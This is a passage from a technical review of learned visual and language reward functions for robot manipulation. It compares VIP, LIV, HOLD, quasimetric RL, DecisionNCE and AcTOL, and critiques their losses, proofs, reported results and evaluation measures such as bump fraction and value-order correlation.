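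The image value loss alone did well on MetaWorld and badly on FrankaKitchen, which Ma and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the smaller dataset. The benefit of combining it with InfoNCE is clearest on FrankaKitchen. On MetaWorld, LIV's lead of 3.9 points is well within its margin of error of 7.5. Ma and colleagues call both parts indispensable, but when they started from random weights on MetaWorld, InfoNCE alone reached 30.8% and the image value loss alone 30.6%, both above LIV's 27.8%. The combination seems to matter most when there is a good pre-trained encoder to preserve.

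The paper reports LIV's success rate on FrankaKitchen as 26.8% in the table that compares starting points but 33.0% in the tables on dataset size and time contrast, apparently for the same experiment. The lower figure is only 1.5 points above time contrast plus InfoNCE, too little to separate them, while the higher one is nearly 8 points above. The paper's headline claim, that LIV fine-tuning raised success by a relative 40% or more in every environment, holds only with the higher figure, because a rise from 22.0% to 26.8% is a relative gain of 22%. With ten demonstrations per task, LIV's lead was larger, at 22.0% against 13.3% for time contrast plus InfoNCE and 7.3% for CLIP without fine-tuning.

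Time contrast plus InfoNCE is the closest alternative to LIV because it also combines a loss on the order of frames with a loss on captions. The two losses have no shared derivation that would suggest how to weight them, so Ma and colleagues tried four values of α in α × (time contrast) + (1 − α) × InfoNCE.

| Weight α on time contrast | FrankaKitchen | MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.3% | 14.4% |
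| 0.3 | 24.0% | Diverged |
| 0.5 | 25.3% | Diverged |
| 0.8 | 24.7% | Diverged |

The weight that worked best on FrankaKitchen, 0.5, made training diverge on MetaWorld. The only weight that didn't make training diverge on MetaWorld left the encoder worse than plain CLIP in both environments. This is a problem for a robotics team, which can't easily judge an encoder without training a policy on it and running the robot.

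LIV trained successfully in both environments with equal weights, which supports the ratio that the proposition suggested. However, Ma and colleagues report no other ratio for LIV, so its own sensitivity to the ratio is unknown. They also used the same fine-tuning settings for all objectives, and a lower learning rate might have kept time contrast plus InfoNCE from diverging.

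## Other ways to teach order: regressed time, preferences and asymmetric distances

VIP's loss does not set the scale of its distances and can rank a detour above a shortcut, and LIV matches a sentence mainly to the last frame of a video. Other objectives each fix one or two of these faults. The most direct one trains a network to predict how many steps separate two images.

### Predicting the number of steps

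Alakuijala and colleagues took this route in HOLD (Human Offline Learned Distances), developed at about the same time as VIP. HOLD has two versions, which learn from the same human videos. HOLD-R takes the current image and the goal image together as input and predicts the number of frames between them. Its loss is

L = Σ ( d(s_t, s_{t+δ}) − δ )²

where s_t is frame t of a video and the sum covers every pair of frames in which one comes δ frames after the other. Any later frame can therefore serve as the goal. HOLD-C uses the single-view time-contrastive loss with its original windows and margin, but its reward depends on the straight-line distance to one goal image, not on a demonstration followed frame by frame.

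Regression sets the scale of the distance, because the output is a number of frames. It also compares every frame of a video with every later one, so a network that fitted a video exactly would give a distance to the goal that never rises during the video. When recordings take routes of different lengths, though, the network learns the average. In the two-route example from the VIP section, HOLD-R would place image A at 1.5 steps from the goal.

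Videos often run on after the task is finished. If a demonstrator pauses at the end, the regression learns that two identical images are several frames apart, so the goal image can end up at a positive distance from itself. Alakuijala and colleagues subtract that distance in the reward:

r = −max( 0, d(s′, g) − d(g, g) ) / T

Here s′ is the image after the robot's action, g is the goal image and T sets the scale. Neither version learns anything about failures, because every training pair or triplet comes from a single video.

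The videos come from Something-Something v2, a collection of 220,847 clips of people handling objects. The clips are about four seconds long and mostly filmed on handheld devices. Alakuijala and colleagues tried a ResNet-50 and a transformer for each version. HOLD-R worked best with a video transformer that takes the three most recent frames plus the goal image, and HOLD-C worked best with the ResNet. The video transformer had already learned to classify the actions in these clips from their labels, an advantage that HOLD-C's ResNet lacked.

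### Which version won

Alakuijala and colleagues trained policies to control simulated robot arms from camera images. In most runs, they added a reward of 1 for success and scaled the learned reward to about a third at the start. HOLD-C beat HOLD-R at pushing a puck, with or without the success reward, and at opening a drawer when the success reward was included. On the drawer task, HOLD-R alone did about as well as the success reward alone.

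With HOLD-C added to the success reward, the pushing policy needed 80,000 steps to reach a level that took 800,000 with the success reward alone. The drawer-opening policy needed 150,000 steps to reach a level that the success reward alone had not reached after 2.75 million. Three easier tasks left little room for improvement, though both versions still helped, and closing a drawer worked with the learned reward alone. HOLD-C also beat R3M's embedding distance on pushing and drawer opening, although it was trained on 200 hours of video and R3M on 3,500. Plain pixel distance also sped up pushing somewhat, so part of the benefit may come from having any dense reward.

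Without the success reward, the pushing policy learned to put the arm where it was in the goal image and ignored the puck. Drawer opening had the same false minimum. To get past it, Alakuijala and colleagues added a goal image with the gripper already in the handle, and switched to the final image once the robot reached that position. They suggest that the arm dominates because its position predicts elapsed time so well. If so, more accurate regression would not fix the problem, since a network can predict time very well from the arm alone.

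Accuracy on human video was a poor guide to performance on the robot. Alakuijala and colleagues measured how well each network ordered the frames of held-out clips, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In both versions of HOLD, the network that worked best on the robot had the lowest score. HOLD-R's video transformer scored 0.67, compared with 0.71 for its ResNets, and HOLD-C's ResNet scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for its transformer.

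Rewarding the raw distance clearly beat rewarding its change on the pushing task, for both versions. The scale of the reward doesn't explain this, because with HOLD-R the change did worse at every value of T from 0.1 to 100. Alakuijala and colleagues think the raw distance may be less noisy, and HOLD-R's errors make that plausible. Its predictions were off by 18 frames on average, in clips that average about 45. The raw distance only has to separate near from far, while one step of progress changes the true distance by a single frame. Errors in neighbouring images partly cancel, but probably not enough to make such a small change easy to detect.

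### A glass on a shelf

HOLD-R has another advantage over an embedding distance because it can give different values for the two directions between a pair of states. Straight-line distance and cosine similarity give the same value both ways. For example, a robot can turn a glass on the edge of a shelf into pieces on the floor in one step, but it can never reverse this. At γ = 0.98, the discounted distance should be 1 from the intact glass to the broken one and 50 in the other direction.

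| Distance assigned to the pair | Shelf to floor (correct: 1) | Floor to shelf (correct: 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 49 too short |
| 25.5 | 24.5 too long | 24.5 too short |
| 50 | 49 too long | Correct |

The top row is the likely one because videos show glasses falling and never reassembling. A robot whose goal image shows the glass on the shelf would then lose only one unit of reward per step after smashing it, as if one more action could restore the glass. Less drastic cases are common in manipulation. For example, dropping a sponge takes one step, but picking it up again may take twenty.

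Alakuijala and colleagues raise this objection against geometric distances in general and note that VIP has the same limitation. HOLD-R only partly avoids it. Its loss includes only pairs in forward order, so a video of an object falling off a shelf trains the distance from shelf to floor. The reverse distance depends on how the network extrapolates, unless another video shows the object returning to the shelf.

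A symmetric distance does no harm when there is only one goal. An encoder could place every state on a line at its correct distance from that goal, and no distance in the other direction would be needed. Symmetry becomes a problem when the same image is a state in one task and the goal in another, as happens throughout VIP's training. Giving the goal as a sentence also avoids this problem, because a separate text encoder embeds the sentence, which is never a state the robot has to leave.

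### Distances with a direction

A quasimetric is a distance that may differ by direction. It still has to be zero from any state to itself and to satisfy the triangle inequality:

d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

The inequality suits goal-reaching because the shortest route from x to z can't be longer than the shortest route that passes through y. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proved that the length of the shortest route between states is always a quasimetric, and that every quasimetric gives the shortest-route lengths in some environment. Restricting a network to quasimetrics therefore doesn't rule out any correct answer. Quasimetrics can also represent the distances between the central position and the three handles, which had no correct layout in Euclidean space.

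Their method, quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), pushes states apart while limiting the length of each observed step:

maximise E[ d(s, g) ], subject to d(s, s′) ≤ cost of the step from s to s′

The average is over randomly paired states and goals. Wang and colleagues compare the maximisation to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The objects stop when the shortest chain is taut, so the distance between them is the length of that chain. In the two-route example, the direct step limits A's distance to 1, and maximisation raises it to exactly 1, however long the detour is.

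VIP's loss also falls as distances grow, but its main terms don't limit that growth. QRL's constraint does, by allowing at most one unit of distance per observed step. In the glass example, the only observed step is from shelf to floor, so the constraint limits that distance to 1. No observed step limits the distance back, so training increases it. With a symmetric distance, the same constraint would limit both directions to 1.

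The objective also applies to states off the successful path. If the data include a gripper jammed beside a handle, training increases that state's distance from the goal until some recorded route prevents any further increase. The four objectives in the earlier sections have no term that separates near misses from the goal in the same scene.

Wang and colleagues proved that QRL recovers the true distances if it searches over all quasimetrics and the sampled states and goals cover the environment. With a slightly relaxed constraint and a network flexible enough to approximate any quasimetric, the result is close to the true distance times a known factor. The proofs assume that actions have predictable effects. *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability* (2026) states that the result is a plain count of steps only if the effects are deterministic, every step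 costs 1, and there is no discounting.

A network needs a special output formula to be a quasimetric by construction. QRL uses the one from *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* (2022). *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that is easier to follow. It adds the ordinary straight-line distance between embeddings x and y to a one-way term, the largest value of max(0, x_m − y_m) over their entries. Suppose each embedding has two entries, and the one-way term uses the first and the straight-line term the second. If the shelf is at (0, 0) and the floor at (49, 1), the distance from shelf to floor is 0 + 1 = 1, and the distance back is 49 + 1 = 50. A gap this large requires separate entries for the two terms. The printed formula applies both terms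 to the same entries, which would limit the longer distance to twice the shorter.

### What direction adds in practice

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of symmetry in MountainCar, a toy problem in which a weak car must build up speed to climb a hill. They trained a quasimetric and a straight-line distance with the same objective on data from random driving.

| Goals used in training | Test | Quasimetric | Symmetric distance |
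|---|---|---|---|
| Hilltop only | Reach the hilltop | 97.7 | 95.4 |
| Many | Reach the hilltop | 95.9 | 96.1 |
| Many | Reach nine other states | 85.6 | 73.3 |

A score of 100 matches a planner with full knowledge of the environment. The symmetric distance did about as well on the hilltop but lost 12 points on the nine varied goals. A reward encoder that people download for any task also has to handle varied goals, as in the last row.

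In simulated tasks with a Fetch robot arm, QRL learned from camera images faster than the methods Wang and colleagues compared it with, even though a single image doesn't show the full state, which breaks the assumption that actions have predictable effects. With exact positions instead of images, QRL learned pushing from about a fifth as many samples as a contrastive method needed.

Zheng and colleagues applied quasimetrics to a real robot arm, using recorded robot data with camera images and no task labels. Their method trains the distance to the goal from a state and action to match the distance to the goal from a later state in the same recording, plus an amount for each step in between. Learning across many steps limits the build-up of small errors over a long task. They report that the robot could join separately recorded skills into a longer task, which they describe as a first for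 this kind of training on a real robot. They prove that, with finitely many states and full coverage, the learned policy is at least as good as the behaviour in the recordings, which is a weaker result than Wang and colleagues'. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) cautions that such multistep methods need stronger assumptions than one-step learning and perform worse when the quasimetric form doesn't fit the problem.

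Both methods learn from a robot acting in the environment where it will be tested, so neither can replace an encoder pre-trained on human video. QRL's constraint requires only pairs of consecutive states and a cost, not actions, so it could in principle be applied to Ego4D. But two randomly chosen frames would usually come from different homes, with no recorded route between them, so most of the training would push apart scenes that are already easy to distinguish.

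### Preferring the segment that fits the sentence

When goals are given as sentences, direction matters less than how training links the sentence to the order of the frames. LIV's published loss relies on the last frame to make this link. *DecisionNCE* instead compares whole segments of video using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning scores into preferences. If two segments have total rewards R₁ and R₂, the probability that the first is preferred is e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂). For totals of 0.5 and −0.1, that probability is 65%.

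Nobody has to label the preferences. The method assumes that a video captioned "open microwave" fits that sentence better than a video with another caption does. At each training step, the program picks a random starting frame from each video in the batch and a random later frame as the end. In the first variant, DecisionNCE-P, a segment's total reward is its gain in similarity to the sentence l:

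Δ = cos(φ(end), ψ(l)) − cos(φ(start), ψ(l))

This is the telescoping sum of the step-change rewards along the segment, so the frames in between drop out. The loss is InfoNCE over segments:

L = −log [ e^Δ / Σ_j e^Δ_j ]

where Δ belongs to the matching segment and the sum covers all segments in the batch, each scored against the same sentence. Training therefore acts directly on the total that a planner would later maximise.

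Random sampling gives the frames an order on average, because the end frame of a matching segment moves toward the sentence, the start frame moves away from it, and later frames are more likely to be ends. For a five-frame video, the paper's sampling formula gives these chances.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being the end | 0 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Chance of being the start | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
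| Difference | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.02 | +0.42 |

If every segment pulls equally hard, the net pull toward the sentence increases from frame to frame. This is only a tendency, because the loss compares a segment with segments from other videos, not with a reversed copy of itself. A segment whose similarity drops by 0.1 can still score better than mismatched ones that drop by 0.3. The last frame still gets by far the most pull.

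The other variant, DecisionNCE-T, compares the sentence with the direction of change in the embedding:

Δ = cos( φ(end) − φ(start), ψ(l) )

If every change points exactly along the sentence's embedding, the similarity to the sentence rises at every step. But the cosine doesn't depend on a change's size, so a tiny change in the right direction scores as high as a large one. The similarity could therefore stay almost flat for most of a video and jump at the end.

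Both variants start from CLIP and train on EPIC-KITCHENS, as LIV does. DecisionNCE compares rewards by running the MPPI planner in FrankaKitchen with sentences as goals. The reward is the change in similarity to the sentence or, for R3M, the change in its language head's score.

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.6% |
| R3M, language head | 3.6% |
| LIV | 5.4% |
| DecisionNCE-P | 10.1% |
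| DecisionNCE-T | 12.2% |

DecisionNCE-T doubled LIV's success rate but still failed seven times out of eight, even though each search started from a recorded expert motion that had already brought the gripper close to the object.

Some failures on video show what the encoder had learned instead of the task. In EPIC-KITCHENS, people who "move" something usually take it away from the centre of the picture. On a robot video where a drying rack moved toward the centre, the reward fell when it should have risen. The encoder also could not distinguish turning an appliance on from turning it off, since the hand moves in nearly the same way in both. It did better with opening and closing, where the reward fell when the sentence described the opposite action.

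The assumption about captions also has exceptions. Two videos captioned "open microwave" and "open the microwave" show the same task, but the loss treats each video as a mismatch for the other's caption. The paper acknowledges this and reports that training worked despite the noise.

### When the clip outlasts the action

All these ways of using sentences rely to some degree on clips ending with the finished task. *Provable Ordering and Continuity in Vision-Language Pretraining for Generalizable Embodied Agents*, which introduces a method called AcTOL, argues that real clips often don't. A clip captioned "open cupboard" may continue as the person reaches for a plate. LIV then pulls the caption toward an image of the person reaching, and treats the fully open door as an earlier stage of the task. VIP avoids this problem because it needs no caption.

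AcTOL avoids choosing a goal frame. It starts from the gap between two frames' similarities to the sentence:

gap(i, j) = | cos(φ(i), ψ(l)) − cos(φ(j), ψ(l)) |

Frames close in time should have a small gap and distant frames a large one. The ordering loss is another form of InfoNCE:

L_order = −log [ e^(−gap(i,j)) / Σ_k e^(−gap(i,k)) ]

where k runs over the frames at least as far from frame i in time as frame j is. Unlike the original triplet loss, which applied the same margin to every distant frame, this one ranks all the sampled frames by their distance in time.

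A second loss smooths the path of the images through the embedding. It takes a stretch of video from frame a to frame b and penalises each frame in between for straying from the straight line that joins the two ends:

L_smooth = average of ‖φ(t) − m(t)‖² / (2 v(t)), where v(t) = (t − a)(b − t) / (b − a)

Here m(t) is the point frame t would occupy if the embedding moved along the line at constant speed. The formula comes from the Brownian bridge, a random path with fixed ends. Over ten frames, v is 2.5 in the middle and 0.9 next to either end, so the path can vary more in the middle. The total loss is L_order + 100 L_smooth.

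The smoothing loss could also help with goal images, although the paper uses only sentences as goals. If the frame embeddings were evenly spaced along a straight line, the distance to the last one would fall by the same amount at each step. An encoder that gave every frame the same embedding would also have zero smoothing loss, but the ordering loss discourages that.

### What AcTOL's proofs establish

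The main theorem is that when the ordering loss gets close enough to its lowest possible value, frames nearer in time always have smaller gaps, and frames equally far from a given frame have nearly equal gaps. For any three frames in order, the largest gap must be between the outer two, so the middle frame's similarity lies between theirs. The similarity therefore only rises or only falls over the whole clip, in fairly even steps.

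However, the theorem doesn't determine whether the similarity rises or falls. Similarities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 have the same ordering loss as 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a robot rewarded with the second set would earn more for undoing the task. The loss also never compares a video with the wrong sentence. Both the direction and the link between words and pictures presumably come from CLIP, whose weights AcTOL starts from.

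The property also doesn't solve the problem of clips that continue after the task is done. If the cupboard is open at frame 6 of 10, a good reward should peak at frame 6. A curve with no bumps can't peak partway through the clip, so an encoder that satisfied the theorem on this clip would rank an earlier or later frame above frame 6. AcTOL drops the requirement that the last frame match best, but its ideal curve still peaks at one end of the clip.

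The stated margin also requires the gap to grow by more than 1 with each extra step away in time. Plain cosines can't differ by more than 2, so ten frames can't meet this requirement, but they could if the cosines were multiplied by a large factor, as in CLIP.

The continuity theorem adds little to this. It shows that two frames with similar embeddings have similar scores against the sentence, which is true of any encoder whose scores are cosines. It would be more useful to show that neighbouring frames have similar embeddings. The proof bounds the distance between the embeddings of consecutive frames in a stretch of n frames by 2/n + √n, but this is always more than 2, the maximum distance between embeddings of length 1.

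The smoothing loss did help in imitation experiments. With five demonstrations per task in FrankaKitchen, policies using AcTOL's frozen embeddings succeeded 42.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% without the smoothing loss, 28.6% for R3M, 25.3% for DecisionNCE and 20.6% for LIV. AcTOL was also less sensitive to wording. When the instruction changed from "open microwave" to a phrase like "Please open microwave for me", average success fell by 11.6 points with LIV and 2.1 with DecisionNCE, but barely changed with AcTOL.

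The evidence on rewards is much thinner. The AcTOL paper only plots similarity to a sentence over a few videos that each contain two actions in a row, and doesn't test this reward with a planner or policy. On a kitchen video, AcTOL's reward for "open cupboard" peaked when the door was open and then declined, while the rewards from R3M and DecisionNCE kept rising. On two more videos, in which a person or a robot did something and then reversed it, only AcTOL's reward rose and fell at the right times. A good reward would behave this way, but the result doesn't follow from the theorem, which would rule out a rise and fall within a training clip.

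## Distance curves on recorded demonstrations

An engineer can test an embedding-distance reward without a robot by plotting its distance curve for a recorded demonstration. For years, researchers mostly judged these curves by eye on a handful of videos. Counts and correlations have since replaced this visual check, but they measure different properties, so a curve can score well on one measure and badly on another.

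### Three ways to score a curve

The bump fraction is the share of steps at which the distance rises, averaged over a set of videos. A reward histogram groups the step-change rewards by size, so it distinguishes a curve with many small rises from one with a few large ones.

In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) introduced value-order correlation (VOC) to replace what they call the "eye-test". VOC ranks a video's frames by predicted value and correlates that ranking with their order in time. A score of 1 means the two orders match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. For an embedding distance, the predicted value is the negative of the distance. *TOPReward* (2026) describes VOC as standard practice and computes it on 497 successful robot episodes.

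Four made-up curves of six frames each show how the measures differ.

| Distance to the last frame | Bump fraction | VOC |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5, 4.9, 4.8, 4.7, 4.6, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5, 3, 4, 1, 2, 0 | 0.4 | 0.89 |
| 3, 2, 1, 5, 4, 0 | 0.2 | 0.14 |

Neither the bump fraction nor VOC distinguishes an even descent from a long flat stretch with a drop at the end. A histogram of the rewards does, because the flat curve has four rewards of 0.1 and one of 4.6, while the even descent has five rewards of 1. The zigzag curve, 5, 3, 4, 1, 2, 0, has the most bumps but would do little harm to a planner that looks two steps ahead, since the distance always falls over two steps. The last curve has half as many bumps, but the same planner would stop at its third frame, because the distance then jumps from 1 to 5. VOC reflects this hump, but the bump fraction ranks the curve above the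 zigzag.

A histogram would also miss a hump made of many small rises in a row, because it discards their order.

### VIP's bumps

Ma and colleagues measured bump fractions for VIP and four other encoders on their own robot videos, which show a Franka arm closing a drawer, pushing a bottle, placing a toy melon on a plate and folding a towel. Each video has 50 frames, recorded at 25 frames per second.

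The last column of the table converts each bump fraction into an equivalent amount of noise, assuming that the distance falls steadily and that each frame adds an independent, normally distributed error. The noise is given as the standard deviation of that error, in units of one step's progress.

| Encoder | Bump fraction | Bumps in a 50-frame video | Equivalent noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIP | 0.243 | 12 | 1.0 |
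| R3M | 0.323 | 16 | 1.5 |
| ResNet50 (ImageNet labels) | 0.366 | 18 | 2.1 |
| MoCo (ImageNet) | 0.380 | 19 | 2.3 |
| CLIP | 0.438 | 21 | 4.5 |

Even with VIP, the distance rises at about a quarter of steps. With CLIP, it rises at close to half, as it would on a curve with no trend.

These fractions depend heavily on the frame rate, because neighbouring frames are only a twenty-fifth of a second apart and the arm barely moves in that time. Under the noise assumption, keeping every fifth frame would cut VIP's bump fraction from 0.243 to below 0.001, and CLIP's to about 0.22. Real errors in neighbouring frames are probably correlated, so the actual drop could be much smaller. The bump fraction also doesn't measure how often a planner would get stuck. VIP's bumps might be brief flickers, which a 12-step planner would ignore, or they might form a few long humps, which could stop it.

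VIP and R3M are the most informative pair in the table because they use the same type of network and the same training videos, though R3M also has a language loss. The gap between them is 0.08, and the reported spreads are 0.066 for VIP and 0.076 for R3M. These spreads are probably standard deviations across videos, in which case R3M's curve would be smoother than VIP's on a fair number of individual videos.

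On Ego4D, Ma and colleagues took the first 50 frames of every longer clip and treated the 50th as the goal. MoCo's bump fraction was 0.398. VIP again had the lowest fraction, but it was higher than on the robot videos, while R3M's was not. VIP's lead over R3M on Ego4D must therefore be less than 0.08, even though both encoders trained on Ego4D. The excerpts don't always show a whole task, and if the person spends the first 30 frames looking around, the distance need not fall during those frames.

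In the reward histograms for the robot videos, VIP had about 20% more rewards than R3M in the first positive bin, which holds small steps toward the goal. It also had fewer negative rewards and, unlike R3M, almost no extreme rewards in either direction. If every curve starts at distance 1 and ends at 0, as in the paper's plots, the rewards in each video must sum to 1. An encoder with large positive rewards therefore tends to have large negative rewards that offset them.

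The same pattern held against every other encoder, including the least-squares encoder, so value training alone doesn't explain VIP's smoothness. A plausible reason is that VIP's loss puts extra weight on the worst step, though the histograms can't confirm this.

### The same data with two losses

The sliding-door experiment from the VIP section better isolates the effect of the training loss. Ma and colleagues trained a second two-dimensional encoder on the same 100 demonstrations, using R3M's implementation of time contrast but not R3M's language loss.

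VIP's distance fell smoothly on the held-out demonstration. On the same demonstration, the time-contrastive embedding roughly separated early frames from late ones, but its distance curve had many local minima. One might expect this from a loss anchored on an earlier frame instead of the goal.

The evidence is still limited. The paper plots one held-out demonstration of one task from one camera, without bump counts or repeated training runs. Using two dimensions also limits what an encoder can represent, and time contrast might produce a better curve with the 2,048 dimensions that R3M uses. The bump fractions suggest that some of the gap remains at full size, but the language loss again complicates that comparison.

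### LIV's two curves

LIV produces two distance curves for each video, one for each frame's distance to the last frame and one for its distance to the caption. Ma and colleagues plotted both for robot videos and for human kitchen videos outside LIV's training set. The distances generally fell over the course of both kinds of video, and the curves for the last frame were smoother than those for the caption. CLIP's curves for the same robot videos were much noisier. The paper also shows robot videos in which LIV's distance to the caption did not track progress on the task.

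VOC scores on a much larger collection show the same weakness with sentence goals. Ma and colleagues ran LIV on 20 videos from each of 50 robot datasets in the paper that introduced VOC. On datasets with written descriptions, LIV measured the distance to the sentence and scored no better than random. On the rest, it measured the distance to the last frame and did nearly as well as the paper's own method, which asks a large vision-language model how complete the task is in each frame. The two kinds of goal were tested on different datasets, so the scores don't show exactly how much worse sentences are.

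The good result for image goals also needs careful interpretation. As the paper notes, an embedding that captures only image similarity can produce values that rise over time. In most demonstrations, the arm and the object move gradually toward their final positions, so later frames look more like the last one. Image similarity can't produce this rise when the goal is a sentence, because there is no goal image to compare the frames with.

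Some videos contain two opposite actions, such as opening a fridge and then closing it. For these videos, the LIV paper measured the distance to the sentence for the earlier action and to the last frame for the later one. The two curves moved in opposite directions, as they should when one goal undoes the other. The distance to the sentence turned around, so it was not simply falling with time.

Fine-tuning changes the curves considerably. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned LIV on FrankaKitchen demonstrations and plotted the average curve over five demonstrations, one per task.

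| Encoder | Curves for image and sentence | Middle of the video |
|---|---|---|
| LIV before fine-tuning | Far apart | Tracks the image goal but not the sentence |
| LIV fine-tuned with its own objective | End close together | Falls almost in a straight line for both |
| LIV fine-tuned with CLIP's objective | Overlap almost completely | Uneven, with high variance |

CLIP's objective trains only on the last frame, which explains why the two curves overlap but fluctuate in the middle. Combining time contrast with CLIP's objective also gave curves that weren't smooth.

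The straight lines are less impressive than they look, because LIV was fine-tuned on these same demonstrations. Averaging five curves also hides bumps that occur at different moments. If the bumps were independent noise, averaging would reduce it by more than half. On the real robot, fine-tuning smoothed the curves for both kinds of goal, but the LIV paper again shows only plots, without bump fractions.

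### When a rise is correct

All these scores penalize a rise in distance, even when the robot really has moved further from its goal. In one video from the LIV paper, a robot puts a hat on a bottle, and both distance curves have a bump in the middle, when the robot lifts the hat higher than it needs to. Ma and colleagues conclude that the bump reveals a suboptimal action.

Counting the remaining steps supports them. If the robot raises the hat for five steps beyond the necessary height, each of those steps makes the best remaining route one step longer, because the hat has to come back down. A perfect distance would therefore rise at each of the five steps. VIP's monotonicity proposition allows this because it covers only optimal paths.

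LIV's training doesn't teach this directly. Its image loss treats every video as progress toward its last frame, so an encoder that fitted the hat video perfectly would have no bump there. The bump must come from what LIV learned on other videos, and it may reflect only image similarity. A hat held high in the air looks less like a hat on a bottle, so a distance based on appearance would also rise. It would rise just as much if the robot had to lift the hat over an obstacle. The paper includes no such video, so the example can't show whether LIV detects wasted motion or only measures image similarity.

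Robots often need to move away from the goal before reaching it. For example, a robot may pull its gripper back to get a better grip. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that this can wrongly register as a setback when progress is measured by embedding distance. A rise in the distance curve is therefore an error only if the shortest remaining route got shorter at that step. Checking this requires knowing how many steps remain on that route, which a video alone doesn't show.

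*Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) handles part of the problem by sorting the test videos. It computes VOC only on clean successes. For successful runs in which the robot slips and tries again, it uses separate measures that check whether the value drops and then rebounds around the retry. An encoder whose distance fell smoothly through the slip would score poorly on these measures.

### Using breaks to find subgoals

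Long tasks also produce bumps because VIP, R3M and LIV trained mostly on short clips of single actions. In a video where a robot opens a microwave and then moves a kettle, their training doesn't determine how opening the door should affect the distance to a picture of the moved kettle. *Universal Visual Decomposer* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the resulting breaks in the curve to divide a long demonstration into subgoals.

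Their procedure works backward from the end of the video:

1. Take the last frame as the goal and compute every earlier frame's distance to it.
2. Smooth the curve to remove small bumps.
3. Move back from the goal for as long as the distance keeps rising. Where it starts to fall instead, make that frame a subgoal.
4. Cut the video at the subgoal, treat it as the new last frame, and repeat until little of the video is left.

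Suppose six frames have distances 3, 2, 4, 3, 1 and 0 to the last one. Going backward from the last frame, the distances rise from 0 to 1, 3 and 4, then drop to 2 at the second frame. That frame becomes a subgoal, and the procedure recomputes the first frame's distance to this new subgoal. Zhang and colleagues keep subgoals more than 20 frames apart so that leftover noise doesn't split the video into fragments. The procedure needs no training and takes about a hundredth of a second on a video of 698 frames, not counting the time to encode the images.

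The FrankaKitchen test of the subgoals used 513 demonstrations in which people operated four of seven objects in varying orders. Policies were trained by behaviour cloning on 16 of the 24 orders and tested on the other eight. The ordinary policy received the final image as its goal throughout, while the other received the next subgoal at each stage.

| Encoder | All four subtasks done: final image | With subgoals | Share of subtasks done: final image | With subgoals |
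|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIP | 3.5% | 18.8% | 23.6% | 56.6% |
| R3M | 1.4% | 8.4% | 22.3% | 42.7% |
| LIV | 0.8% | 6.6% | 11.6% | 49.6% |
| CLIP | 0.5% | 7.3% | 11.9% | 40.3% |
| DINOv2 | 1.2% | 5.5% | 26.1% | 44.6% |

Subgoals helped with every encoder on the new orders but made little difference on the orders used in training. In tests with VIP, subgoals picked at random or within a fixed window worked less well, so their position matters.

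Zhang and colleagues argue that encoders trained to produce steadily falling distances are better suited to finding subgoals. VIP and LIV gained the most in the share of subtasks completed, which supports this. The results for complete successes support it less clearly, because CLIP gained 6.8 percentage points, more than LIV's 5.8, even though CLIP was trained on still images and has the bumpiest curves in the VIP comparison. Smoothing and the minimum spacing probably compensate for many of the differences between encoders.

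The breaks also tend to separate reaching for an object from moving it, so they don't match what a person would call subtasks. These subgoals worked better than the final frames of human-defined subtasks with the simple policy network, but worse on new orders with a transformer that could use earlier frames.

Zhang and colleagues tested three tasks on a real Franka arm, starting with part of each task already done. The ordinary policy never completed any of them. With subgoals, the robot succeeded in 25% of attempts at putting an apple in an oven, 25% at serving fries and racking the bowl, and 15% at folding a cloth.

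The subgoals can also supply a reward. In one experiment, a policy had to learn a four-part kitchen task by trial and error from a single video. With the final image as the goal, it never completed the task with either encoder, VIP or R3M. It tended to get stuck on sliding the cabinet, which changes the picture more than the other subtasks. When the reward used the distance to the next subgoal, success averaged 65% with both encoders, and the best runs reached 100%. That reward also included a bonus for reaching each subgoal, which the final-image reward lacked, so shorter distances may not account for the whole gain.

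Some runs still failed because the policy moved the gripper back and forth, apparently to collect reward. Under a pure step-change reward, the gains and losses from this movement almost cancel, so the policy may have exploited the bonuses or the limits on each reward. The subgoals came from a successful video that contains no such movement, and the video's distance curves did not reveal the problem.

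### A perfect score for a clock

A program that ignored the images and counted frames would get a VOC of 1 on every video. Its curve would have no bumps, and its rewards would all be equal. Liang and colleagues included such a program in a test of 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots, many of them showing failures or setbacks. They measured VOC on the successful runs. They also used an F1 score to measure how well each model detected the steps at which the true state of the task got worse. The F1 score is 1 if the model finds every such step and raises no false alarms.

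| Reward model | VOC | F1 for setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | 1.000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, shown the frames in order | 0.929 | 0.354 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.272 |

The clock had the highest VOC but detected no setbacks. RoboReward-4B, a model trained to grade robot videos, had a higher VOC than VLAC-Cut but was much worse at detecting setbacks. The test didn't include VIP or LIV. Most of the models it covered are large vision-language models, and many process several frames together, so they can use frame order as a shortcut. Ma and colleagues found the same shortcut in their own method. When they gave the vision-language model a video in its normal order, its estimates rose steadily whether or not the robot succeeded, so they shuffled the frames.

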